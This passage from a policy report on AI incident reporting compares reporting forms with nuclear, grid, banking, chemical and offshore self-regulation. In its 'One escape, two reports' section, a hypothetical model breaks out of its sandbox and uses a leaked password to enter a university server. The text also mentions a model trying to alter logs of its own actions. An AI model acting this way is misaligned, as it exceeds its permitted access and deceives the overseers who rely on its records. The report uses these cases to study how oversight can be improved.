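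Some of this came from the design of the form. Many of its questions asked whether an organisation did something, but not how, so companies described safety tests but rarely gave results, and often didn't distinguish what they were doing from what they planned to do. Bogen and colleagues recommend mixing fixed and open questions and asking for some numbers. They also warn that companies may resist stronger comparison if it exposes their weaknesses, and mention an earlier study in which participants objected to a proposal to rank the reports.

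The OECD (2026) launched a second version in May, with a more structured form and separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The new version should make answers easier to compare within each group. But its main aim is to attract more participants, especially small firms, and a form that suits a small software company is unlikely to get much detail from OpenAI.

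The EU's form is the most demanding. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice, lists nine items for a report on a serious incident, including the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the developer's response, the root cause, and any related patterns, such as data on near misses. A developer can leave the root cause and the patterns for later, but must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a complete final report within 60 days of resolving it. If the developer doesn't know something, it must say so.

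The Commission turned this list into a template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, says one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which suggests that the template lacks one. Without such a field, an analyst could count one incident several times, though adding it would be easy. Most of the nine items call for a description in the developer's own words, so the EU's form is better for understanding a single incident than for comparing many.

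### One escape, two reports

A hypothetical case shows how much a company must still decide for itself when it fills in a common form. A developer is testing an unreleased model in a sandbox, and an engineer has misconfigured a proxy, a server that relays network traffic. The model finds the mistake, reaches the internet, and uses a leaked password to log in to a university's server. It reads one file and changes nothing. After 40 minutes, another engineer notices and shuts it down.

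Suppose this happens at two developers and both report it on the OECD's form. The table shows the form's seven required fields and some of the optional ones.

| Field | Type of answer | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title (required) | Free | Model escaped sandbox and entered university server | Proxy misconfigured during internal test |
| Description (required) | Free | A full sequence of events, with times | A research model briefly made unintended external connections |
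| How the AI system was involved (required) | Fixed list, with room to comment | Direct cause | Human error |
| Who is reporting (required) | Part fixed, part free | Employee of the developer | Employee of the developer |
| Supporting material (required) | Free | Logs of the model's actions | A link to the company's safety framework |
| Severity (required) | Fixed list | Incident | Hazard |
| Type of harm (required) | Fixed list | Economic or property | Other: none identified |
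| Date (optional) | Fixed format | 3 March | Blank |
| Name and version of the system (optional) | Free | Unreleased research model, with its internal name | Blank |
| Degree of autonomy (optional) | Fixed list | High, with no human involved | Medium, with a human supervising |
| Steps to reproduce the event (optional) | Free | Described | Blank |

Both developers completed every required field, and Developer B hasn't lied. A person did misconfigure the proxy, and an engineer was supervising, though not very closely. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it leads to one of several listed harms, and as a hazard if it plausibly could. Reading one file on someone else's server could be classified as either. An analyst who counted the reports would find one incident and one hazard, although the two events were identical. A fixed set of answers makes reports easy to count, but companies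 can still choose different answers for the same event.

The reporting body could narrow this gap by asking about facts instead of judgements. It could ask whether the model acted on a computer the developer doesn't control, how many minutes passed before anyone noticed, who noticed first, and whether the company had released the model. Developer B would have had to answer "yes" to the first question and "40" to the second, or lie, which is much riskier than choosing a mild word from a list. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would have had to answer that the victim noticed first.

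Fixed questions only cover what their author thought of, though. Before July 2026, few people would have thought to ask whether a model had tried to alter the records of its own actions. A form therefore also needs to ask for an account in the developer's own words, and the EU's items do this better than the OECD's. If the escape counted as a serious incident under EU rules, which Developer B would probably dispute, those items would have required it to describe the chain of events and, in its final report, explain which inputs and failed safeguards contributed.

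### Common forms in American hospitals

American medicine has tried something similar on a much larger scale. A 2005 federal law allows hospitals to send reports of errors and near misses to patient safety organisations, which analyse them and advise the hospital. The reports are privileged, so they generally cannot be used in lawsuits. Hospitals can choose among many such organisations. To make the organisations' data comparable, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the federal agency that oversees the programme, publishes standard definitions and fields called Common Formats. The organisations can remove identifying details and pass the data to a national database. Anyone can then look up patterns and trends in the data, according to the *Patient Safety Tip Sheet* (2021) from ASHRM, an association of hospital risk managers.

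The US Patient Safety Organization programme is close to what several of the 2026 proposals would build for AI, with legal protection, a choice of recipients and one common form. The inspector general of the US health department has evaluated it twice. HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) found that more than half of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and nearly all of those considered it valuable. But HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the programme "has fallen short" in improving safety nationally.

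These findings are compatible, because a hospital can benefit from advice on its own errors even if adding them to the national database reveals little. Two of the inspector general's four recommendations, listed in Patient Safety Learning's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), suggest what went wrong with the database. One is that the government clarify how it protects the data from hackers and what it may use them for. The other is that it look for technologies and new data sources that could help overcome the database's problems. AI developers would worry even more about how a central database protected their secrets, so a reporting body should settle its rules on data protection and use before asking for data.

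Another inquiry found a more basic problem, that hospitals often failed to record harm. The inspector general's staff identified cases in which hospital care had harmed patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 266 events at 154 hospitals, the hospitals had missed 49 per cent, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16 per cent. They were no better at recording severe harm than temporary harm.

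In 46 per cent of the missed cases, staff hadn't considered the event to be harm. In another 18 per cent, the hospital didn't normally record such events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes much of this to the narrow definitions hospitals applied. According to a passage quoted by TechTarget, definitions also varied so much that one hospital might have to report an event that another could ignore.

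The Common Formats couldn't correct this, since an event that a hospital never records doesn't reach any form. Developer B's report has a milder version of the same fault. The three American state laws on frontier AI at least share one definition, though a very narrow one. The hospitals' experience is a reason to agree on a broad definition before designing a form, and to check the companies' own records from time to time, as the inspector general did with hospitals. Such checks would be far easier with five frontier laboratories than with thousands of hospitals.

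### Aligning dozens of cyber rules

In American cybersecurity, federal agencies wrote their own reporting rules, and the government tried to align them afterwards. Dixon and Frase describe how the government has moved from voluntary standards towards compulsory reporting in selected fields. As the requirements accumulated, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, which set up a council of federal agencies to harmonise them. In September 2023 the council counted 45 reporting requirements in force at 22 agencies, with several more proposed.

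The rules differed on what counted as an incident, when the time limit started and what a report had to contain. Some differences had good reasons. A banking regulator needs to know quickly whether a bank can still make payments, while a securities regulator wants investors to hear about anything that affects the share price. The council recommended a model definition, model deadlines and a common form, and suggested that agencies look into a single portal. It couldn't impose any of these, because each agency had to change its own rules and some needed Congress to change the law first.

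The same act was meant to create one broad duty to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The duty would apply to companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water, but only after CISA had written the detailed rule. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026. At the end of 2025, more than three years after Congress passed the law, companies still had no duty to report under it.

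AI has far fewer rules to reconcile, so aligning them now would cost comparatively little. Perset and colleagues argue for their form on the grounds that aligning reporting systems after countries have built them would be costly and inefficient. But the rules are already beginning to diverge. Even the EU has a second template, for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, though the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* mentions the aim of aligning with the OECD's form. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the Under Secretary could copy the EU's items into the American form, and developers that operate in Europe would have little new to write.

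### A pilot or a registry

Two proposals from October 2026 would extend common reporting across borders. At an online meeting on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a small pilot among interested countries, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. The countries would first agree on common categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. Wong wants the pilot to include serious failures and near misses that governments and businesses encounter when they use AI, even if no existing rule requires reporting them.

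This plan starts with definitions and fields and leaves measurement methods alone, which seems the right order because experts agree so little on the methods. The main difficulty may be that few countries have a reporting system to connect. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. But a country without a system has no existing form to replace, so it could adopt the pilot's categories from the start.

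Two weeks earlier, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a more ambitious request for an international body to keep a registry of significant security incidents involving AI models capable of cyberattacks. They think the registry should eventually be public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Someone would have to define "significant", and a developer that expected publication would argue for a narrow definition.

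The scientists' body would also set standards for containing such models, which would initially have to run on computers with no connection to outside networks. That would restrict developers much more than a reporting form does, but it would also make their reports easier to compare, because any outside connection would be a breach. Developer B could no longer report its model's escape as only a misconfigured proxy.

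## Coordinating bodies that raised their members' standards

Comparable reports improve safety only if at least one company changes what it does. Private bodies in three American industries seem to have brought about such changes. Nuclear utilities inspect one another's plants, and power companies write binding rules for the grid they share. In the nineteenth century, New York's banks examined one another and guaranteed one another's debts during panics. The evidence that these bodies worked is uneven, and their failures are at least as relevant to AI as their successes.

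### How nuclear utilities inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

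Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), presents the US nuclear industry's self-regulation after the Three Mile Island accident as a surprising success. Officials said each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. Afterward, they saw unsafe utilities as a threat to all the others, so even the best operators had a selfish reason to improve the worst.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for offshore drilling, described its inspections. A team of about 20 people visits each site every two years. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies for that inspection alone. They study the plant's data for two weeks, spend two weeks on site, and then spend another week or two writing up and reviewing the findings.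 They judge the plant against standards that go beyond the legal minimum. The owner must respond with a plan to fix any problems, and INPO posts useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant.

Once a year, INPO's president privately shows the chief executives the grade of every site, from 1 (the best) to 5. At the 2011 meeting, which 26 executives attended, about 40 per cent of sites had a 1, most of the others had a 2, and an executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO names only the plants with a 1. This gets executives' attention. Michael Morris, who chaired a utility with both nuclear and coal plants, said he always knew what was going on at his reactors but was less clear about the coal units, according to Claims Journal (2010).

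The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own jointly, insures them against plant damage and loss of power. It reads the grades at INPO's office and charges less for sites that do well. No utility has left INPO, and one that did would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight and would risk losing its cover. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes further steps against an unresponsive member: INPO talks to its chief executive, then approaches its board, and finally suspends it. At the time of the report, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

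INPO has no legal authority. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses plants and can fine them or shut them down. Under NRC rules adopted in 1990, the agency's inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's reports but could not keep them or base regulatory action on them, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). INPO argued that publishing its reports would make utilities defensive and encourage them to aim for the legal minimum. The arrangement resembles the separation between NASA and the aviation regulator, except that INPO tells the NRC about serious problems at specific plants.

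### Peach Bottom

Accounts of INPO often treat the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania as the case that established its authority. The National Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the NRC to shut the plant in 1987. But in January 1988 an executive at the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, sent the NRC a long letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, described a sequence of events less flattering to INPO (Austin, 1988).

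INPO's inspectors found declining performance at the plant in December 1984 and told the chief executive. They returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. Managers reacted so defensively that INPO wrote to the chief executive again. The plant kept running throughout, and in late 1986 the inspectors saw some improvement and raised its grade to 4.

Around the same time, Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. The engineers told the company's managers how the operators were behaving and, when that had no effect, went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Pate's chronology first mentions sleeping at this point. In interviews by the company, witnesses later alleged that everyone in the control room had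 been asleep on one occasion, and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights.

INPO had therefore warned Philadelphia Electric privately for more than two years without an adequate response. It had much more influence after the shutdown, when the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. An industry panel that INPO had set up criticised the company's recovery effort, and INPO told a committee of the company's board that management's basic approach hadn't changed. Philadelphia Electric at first refused to show INPO its internal investigation. After Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, the company let one INPO manager read the material at its headquarters.

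Pate's letter blamed the head office for problems the company had tried to blame on the plant. He complained that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held responsible. He asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

An AI body could give OpenAI a poor grade in front of its rivals, but a determined chief executive could ignore it, as Philadelphia Electric's did. Peer pressure worked at Peach Bottom once the government had closed the plant. The government acted because six contractors spoke up, so the lack of whistleblower protection in the July FRONTIER Act looks like a serious omission.

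### Did INPO make the plants safer?

American nuclear plants certainly improved. INPO's 2007 report compares them with the early 1980s.

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum output that a typical plant produced | 63% | Above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant each year | 6 | None at most plants |
| Workers' radiation dose and industrial accident rate | High | About one-seventh of the earlier level |

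The NRC records similar gains since 1985, including a nearly tenfold fall in unplanned shutdowns, but it emphasises improvements in its own regulation. Outside research gives this explanation some support. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats Three Mile Island as a natural experiment in which safety regulation suddenly became much more intense. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) estimates that the risk of unplanned outages fell substantially after efforts led by the NRC. In 1988 the NRC began requiring plants to estimate systematically how likely different failures were, and a study described in UCLA Anderson Review found benefits from such assessments.

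These causes are hard to separate because every American nuclear utility joined INPO at the start, leaving no domestic comparison group. Foreign plants offer a rough comparison. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared reactors in six countries between 1975 and 1984 and found that American performance had stayed "uniformly mediocre" while the others improved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. A-Plant Production Found Lacking*. INPO existed for about half of that period, so it produced no quick gain in output. This doesn't rule out a slower gain, since INPO only began giving overall grades in about 1983.

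For an MIT master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, Khan (1998) built a computer model of how INPO passes information around the industry and linked it to an existing model of a nuclear utility. The simulation can show how shared lessons might improve a plant's performance. Supporters sometimes cite the thesis as proof of INPO's effect, but Khan didn't compare real plants with and without INPO.

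The evidence that INPO's inspectors find problems is better. They reported Peach Bottom's decline about 18 months before the NRC issued a similarly critical assessment. NRC staff told GAO that INPO's evaluations were more comprehensive than the NRC's special team inspections. Still, INPO missed or failed to correct some serious faults. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was found to have a badly degraded reactor lid, which INPO attributed partly to a poor safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

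INPO probably contributed to the improvement, but nobody can say how much. Its own head of industry strategy, Jeff Place, gives the utilities' staff "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

### Newcomers who see no need to join

The NRC has sometimes cut back its own work because INPO was doing similar work. In 1982 it reduced one kind of in-depth inspection from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO had started similar ones. GAO also found that over two years the NRC had decided against issuing about 12 public safety notices because INPO had already warned the utilities, though not the public. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

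The same thing is happening on a larger scale in 2026. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that NRC chair Ho Nieh has defended a plan for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. But that culture is found at the established utilities. In April, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined even INPO's programme for suppliers.

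Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers tend to see INPO as more red tape because they haven't experienced its benefits. Some may change their minds. Oklo, which is backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, hoped to join the supplier programme as early as this year. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

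Technology entrepreneurs founded many of these startups, which resemble AI developers more than the old utilities. Their hesitation suggests that INPO's full membership depended on plant owners sharing a memory of Three Mile Island and all needing the same insurer. A company without that memory or that need may not see why it should let competitors inspect it.

### Making the electricity rules binding

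Power companies had an even stronger reason to coordinate, because a failure on one company's lines can black out its neighbours. Since the 1960s they have had an industry body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote reliability standards. These were voluntary, so a company that ignored them generally faced no federal fine.

On 14 August 2003, 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A task force from the two countries found causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier outages, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). The companies had been given the lessons of those outages but hadn't applied them. According to NERC's *Milestones* (2014), the task force's most important recommendation was that the US government make the standards mandatory and enforceable. The task force also wanted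 NERC to have funding that didn't depend on the companies it oversaw.

In February 2004, before Congress acted, NERC's board told managers to report all violations of the standards to it and to name the companies involved in significant ones (NERC, 2004). It also set up a group to decide how much of this information regulators and the public should see. The board probably hadn't been getting the names routinely, since it had to ask for them six months after the blackout.

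In August 2005 Congress made reliability standards binding and put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in charge, as Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4* explains. Under this arrangement, which resembles FINRA's, NERC writes and enforces the standards, while FERC approves them and can ask for new ones. The first 83 became enforceable on 18 June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to ElectricNet's *Mandatory Reliability Standards Enforceable For First Time Starting June 18* (2007). That was nearly two years after the law passed, even though NERC had decades of standards to build on, so the 180 days that the FRONTIER Act allows for writing several sets of AI rules look optimistic.

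The law's effect on companies' incentives is easier to show than its effect on their behaviour. A violation that had carried no federal fine could now cost $1 million a day. Comparing counts of violations from before and after 2007 would be a poor way to measure compliance, because companies under a binding rule have to report things they could previously have kept quiet, so a rise might mean only that NERC was catching more.

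The record on outages is no clearer. The voluntary system lasted for decades before the 2003 blackout, so going just as long without another blackout that large wouldn't prove that binding rules worked. Big failures have also continued. In February 2021, cold weather cut power to millions of people in Texas. After a similar failure there in 2011, FERC and NERC staff had recommended that power plants protect their equipment against the cold, but this had not become a binding standard. The second failure weakly suggests that binding rules matter. It is also good evidence that a body with legal powers can still leave a known danger to voluntary effort.

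In an article for the think tank CEPA, Christopher Covino proposes the power grid's NERC as a model for regulating AI developers, arguing that it uses the industry's expertise and might win bipartisan support. He accepts that Congress would need a technically competent agency to supervise such a body, and that NERC took decades to develop.

### Rival banks that shared their losses

New York's banks competed for deposits, but each had to accept cheques drawn on the others. In 1853 they set up the New York Clearing House to settle these cheques in one place. On a given day one bank might owe another a large sum, so each wanted to know that the rest were sound. Gorton (2013), in *The Development of Opacity in U.S. Banking*, explains how this concern turned a settlement office into something like a regulator. The Clearing House set minimum levels of capital and reserves, examined its members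 in secret, and required them to publish their balance sheets in the newspapers every week. It also punished members that broke its rules, expelling six and suspending two in its first six years, though it later readmitted some.

In a panic, the Clearing House stopped publishing figures for individual banks, because depositors who could see which bank was weakest would have withdrawn their money from it first and then from the next weakest. The banks usually also stopped paying out cash, which was illegal, but the authorities never enforced the law.

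They then pooled their resources through loan certificates. A bank that was short of cash gave the Clearing House loans or bonds as security and received certificates, which the other banks accepted in place of cash when they settled cheques. This left the bank more cash for its depositors. If the bank failed and its security didn't cover the debt, all the members shared the loss. Gorton argues that the risk of paying for a careless rival gave banks a reason to monitor one another in normal times.

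The public could still judge the system as a whole. During a panic, banks issued certified cheques that the members jointly guaranteed, and people traded them for cash. At the worst point in 1873, it took $1.05 in cheques to buy a dollar in cash. As the premium on cash fell, depositors could see that confidence in the whole group was returning, without learning anything about any particular bank.

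Five of about sixty members failed in the five major panics between 1873 and 1907. This is a good record, but the members were the largest banks in the country and might have survived better than other banks anyway. Members also cooperated better in some panics than in others. *Close but Not a Central Bank* uses data on individual banks to argue that members probably didn't take the united approach that the totals suggest.

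The evidence on secrecy is mixed too. In 1890 the Clearing House disclosed which 24 of its 66 members had borrowed certificates, and only one member failed, according to the New Bagehot Project. That was the mildest of its crises, so it was an easy test of disclosure. Acting early may have mattered more than secrecy. The New Bagehot Project found that in 1884 the members agreed to issue certificates while the runs were still confined to three banks, and they contained the panic without suspending cash payments.

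When rumours spread about a particular bank, the Clearing House sent in examiners and then published a certificate that the bank was solvent. According to Gorton, it did so even when its committee privately had doubts. This is a worrying precedent for a similar body run by AI developers. After an incident, it could be tempted to vouch for a member despite its doubts, because a frightening report about one developer might hurt them all.

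### The trust companies in 1907

The Clearing House protected only its members. Trust companies took deposits much as banks did but kept less cash in reserve. In 1903 the Clearing House told trust companies that settled their cheques through its members to hold more cash, and most gave up the service instead.

In October 1907 speculators tried and failed to corner the shares of a copper company. The president of the Knickerbocker Trust, one of the largest trust companies in New York, had business ties to them. On 21 October the Clearing House member bank that settled Knickerbocker's cheques announced it would stop doing so. The next day depositors withdrew about $8 million before Knickerbocker suspended payments. Runs spread to other trust companies, which had no right to the Clearing House's loan certificates.

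The panic reached the banks anyway. Tallman and Moen show in *Liquidity Creation Without a Lender of Last Resort* that the six largest national banks in New York deliberately acted as emergency lenders, although no law required them to. The Federal Reserve, which opened in 1914 to prevent such panics, took over that role.

The Clearing House raised its members' standards, and the companies that found those standards too costly moved outside its reach. Some AI companies are already outside their industry's coordinating bodies. xAI doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the planned Standards Authority probably won't include Meta in its first assessments, and neither body covers the Chinese laboratories. If one of these companies caused a disaster, the careful developers would suffer from the public reaction even though they had no power to inspect that company.

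### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

Of the three bodies, only INPO had all four possible sources of strength: members who would suffer from one another's failures, a small membership, a penalty that hurt, and a government ready to step in.

| Body | Would members suffer from one another's failures? | Members | What a bad member could lose | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes, through public fear and tougher regulation | 26 utilities in 2011 | Standing among peers, cheap insurance or any insurance | The NRC can shut a plant |
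| NERC before the 2005 law | Yes, through the shared grid | Many power companies | Little | No power to enforce the standards |
| NERC since 2007 | Yes, through the shared grid | Many power companies | Up to $1 million a day | FERC approves standards and oversees enforcement |
| New York Clearing House | Yes, through runs and shared losses | About 60 banks | Access to cheque clearing and emergency loans | Weak, with no central bank |
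| AI developers in December 2026 | Partly | About five American laboratories | Mostly reputation | State laws with small fines, and no federal reporting law |

The two NERC rows come closest to an experiment, because the companies and the grid stayed much the same while the penalties changed. Before the 2005 law, the companies could already black one another out, but NERC had no serious penalty and not all of them followed its voluntary standards. INPO, the Clearing House and today's NERC all have a serious penalty and members who would suffer from one another's failures. NERC also shows that a body can work with many members, and the Clearing House managed for decades with little government help. But these are three bodies with good reputations, and others may have had the same advantages and failed.

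AI developers' fates are only partly linked. A catastrophe at one laboratory could bring restrictions on all of them, as Three Mile Island did for the utilities. But after the Hugging Face breach, in which nobody was hurt, California sued only OpenAI. A rival may even gain from a moderately bad incident, because a customer who loses confidence in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic or Google the same day. The utilities' precedent is discouraging, because they also felt little solidarity until the partial meltdown in 1979.

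The small number of laboratories makes it easier to inspect them all and to notice which are missing, but it also makes INPO's method harder to copy. Two-thirds of an INPO team may come from other utilities, which mostly run reactors of a few known designs. An Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things worth billions of dollars. The National Commission heard a similar warning about oil companies' technology. Developers could limit such visits to matters like sandboxes and monitoring, where they have fewer secrets to protect, and leave the rest to permanent staff who agree not to work for a laboratory for some years after leaving. INPO matches industry salaries to keep its experts. Doing so in AI would be expensive, but companies that spend billions on training could afford it.

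Above all, developers lack a serious penalty. The closest equivalent to NEIL would be an insurer that they owned jointly, with premiums based on inspectors' findings. Each developer would then pay for the others' accidents, as the New York banks did, and would have a reason to object if one of them neglected safety. But utilities needed NEIL to protect their plants, whereas an AI developer can release a model without insurance, so Congress would probably have to require it. Thomas's idea of limiting federal purchases to companies that comply would add some pressure.

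*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary bodies can make good use of AI developers' expertise. Two of its seven recommendations are for national regulators, which fits the experience at Peach Bottom. If AI developers build a strong inspectorate, Congress should expect to hear that it makes federal inspectors unnecessary. The NRC accepted a mild version of that argument in 1982 and is accepting a stronger one now, while most companies in the newest field it regulates have yet to join INPO.

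## Coordinating bodies whose members diverged or whose powers passed to the state

The utilities created INPO because the public had blamed all of them for one accident. American chemical companies were in a similar position after December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. They responded with a shared programme of safety and environmental rules, but at first it had no outside inspectors and in practice no penalties. The offshore oil industry later created a safety body, but many companies never joined it. Two older attempts, the industrial codes of the New Deal and Wall Street's self-regulation, gave private groups legal authority, but the government or the courts later took back much of that authority.

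### Chemical companies that joined and did no better

The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one company from another. The industry's main trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes its six codes, which contain more than 100 management practices on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

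The codes prescribed procedures, not results. A company had to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but it set its own target and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each year it assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time of the study. A member of its board called the approach "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The approach was lenient partly because antitrust law often limits the penalties competitors can agree to impose on one another.

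King and Lenox could test the programme because the Environmental Protection Agency had collected reports of toxic emissions from individual factories since 1987. They followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, until 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and product type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

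The companies that joined tended to be large and well known, and to pollute more than others in the same line of business. After 1990 they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than companies outside the programme. The industry as a whole cleaned up faster than before, but members kept to their old pace, so the acceleration came from non-members. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade.

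The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because this test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

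King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism. Membership made careful and careless companies look alike, so a heavy polluter could join for its reputation and change very little. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after Bhopal, and less once Responsible Care had begun. The programme therefore seems to have protected the industry from its members' accidents, whether or not members had fewer of them. This could weaken self-regulation over time, because companies that suffer less from rivals' accidents have less reason to make rivals prevent them.

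The evidence on accidents is better for the programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Because companies chose whether to join, a simple comparison could mislead. They therefore used regulatory pressure over pollution, which made companies more likely to join but, they assume, didn't affect accidents directly. By this method, membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. When they compared members with similar non-members, the benefit was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large. Companies may have been more willing to act on shared advice about accidents than about emissions, because an explosion destroys their own equipment, whereas their neighbours bear much of the harm from emissions.

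Critics and the industry agreed on bringing in outsiders as a remedy. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that an industry spokesman answered the earlier findings by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited the research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

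Outside certification became compulsory in 2005, but its measured results are disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant average effect on accidents over the same years. Certification might have had a small benefit that these studies couldn't detect, but confirming that a company has a waste programme doesn't establish that it is producing less waste.

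AI developers' safety frameworks resemble the Responsible Care codes, since each company largely sets its own thresholds. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audits could have the same weakness as the chemical certificates unless the Under Secretary required frameworks to include results. The main difference is that researchers could judge Responsible Care because plants reported emissions to the government whether or not their owners belonged to the programme, whereas AI has no equivalent figures. If the planned Standards Authority achieved as little as Responsible Care did on pollution, outsiders could not show it.

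### An offshore safety body inside the oil lobby

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history. Claims Journal reported that the presidential commission that investigated it considered an oil industry version of INPO, and that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said this would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

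In its final report, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill called it essential that the new safety body be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association and main lobbyist. API already wrote technical standards that the government adopted as regulations. One industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost any operator could manage. API had also opposed a change to incident reporting that would have helped identify risks. At a December 2010 meeting, the commission's staff said that a lobbying group should not run the new body, and that the body should be able to reward and punish companies (Insurance Journal, 2010).

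The industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety within API anyway. It collects data from its members each year on incidents, maintenance and federally required safety audits, and shares lessons from what went wrong. It also uses the data to decide which good-practice guides to write, according to World Oil (2022). Its first report recorded no deaths, no loss of well control and no spill of 10,000 gallons or more in members' Gulf operations in 2013, according to *Making Offshore Operations Even Safer* on API's website (Green, 2015).

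The value of such figures depends on who belongs to the Center. The Center says its members accounted for 78 per cent of offshore activity in federal waters in 2024, and Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore safety, found this consistent with the regulator's data on hours worked. But the non-members include several important Gulf operators, the company with by far the most violations in 2024, and all but two of the drilling contractors. The blog also compared the deaths in the Center's reports with the regulator's count of deaths at work.

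| Year | Regulator's count | Center's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 2 |
| 2021 | 2 | 1 |
| 2022 | 5 | 0 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 3 |

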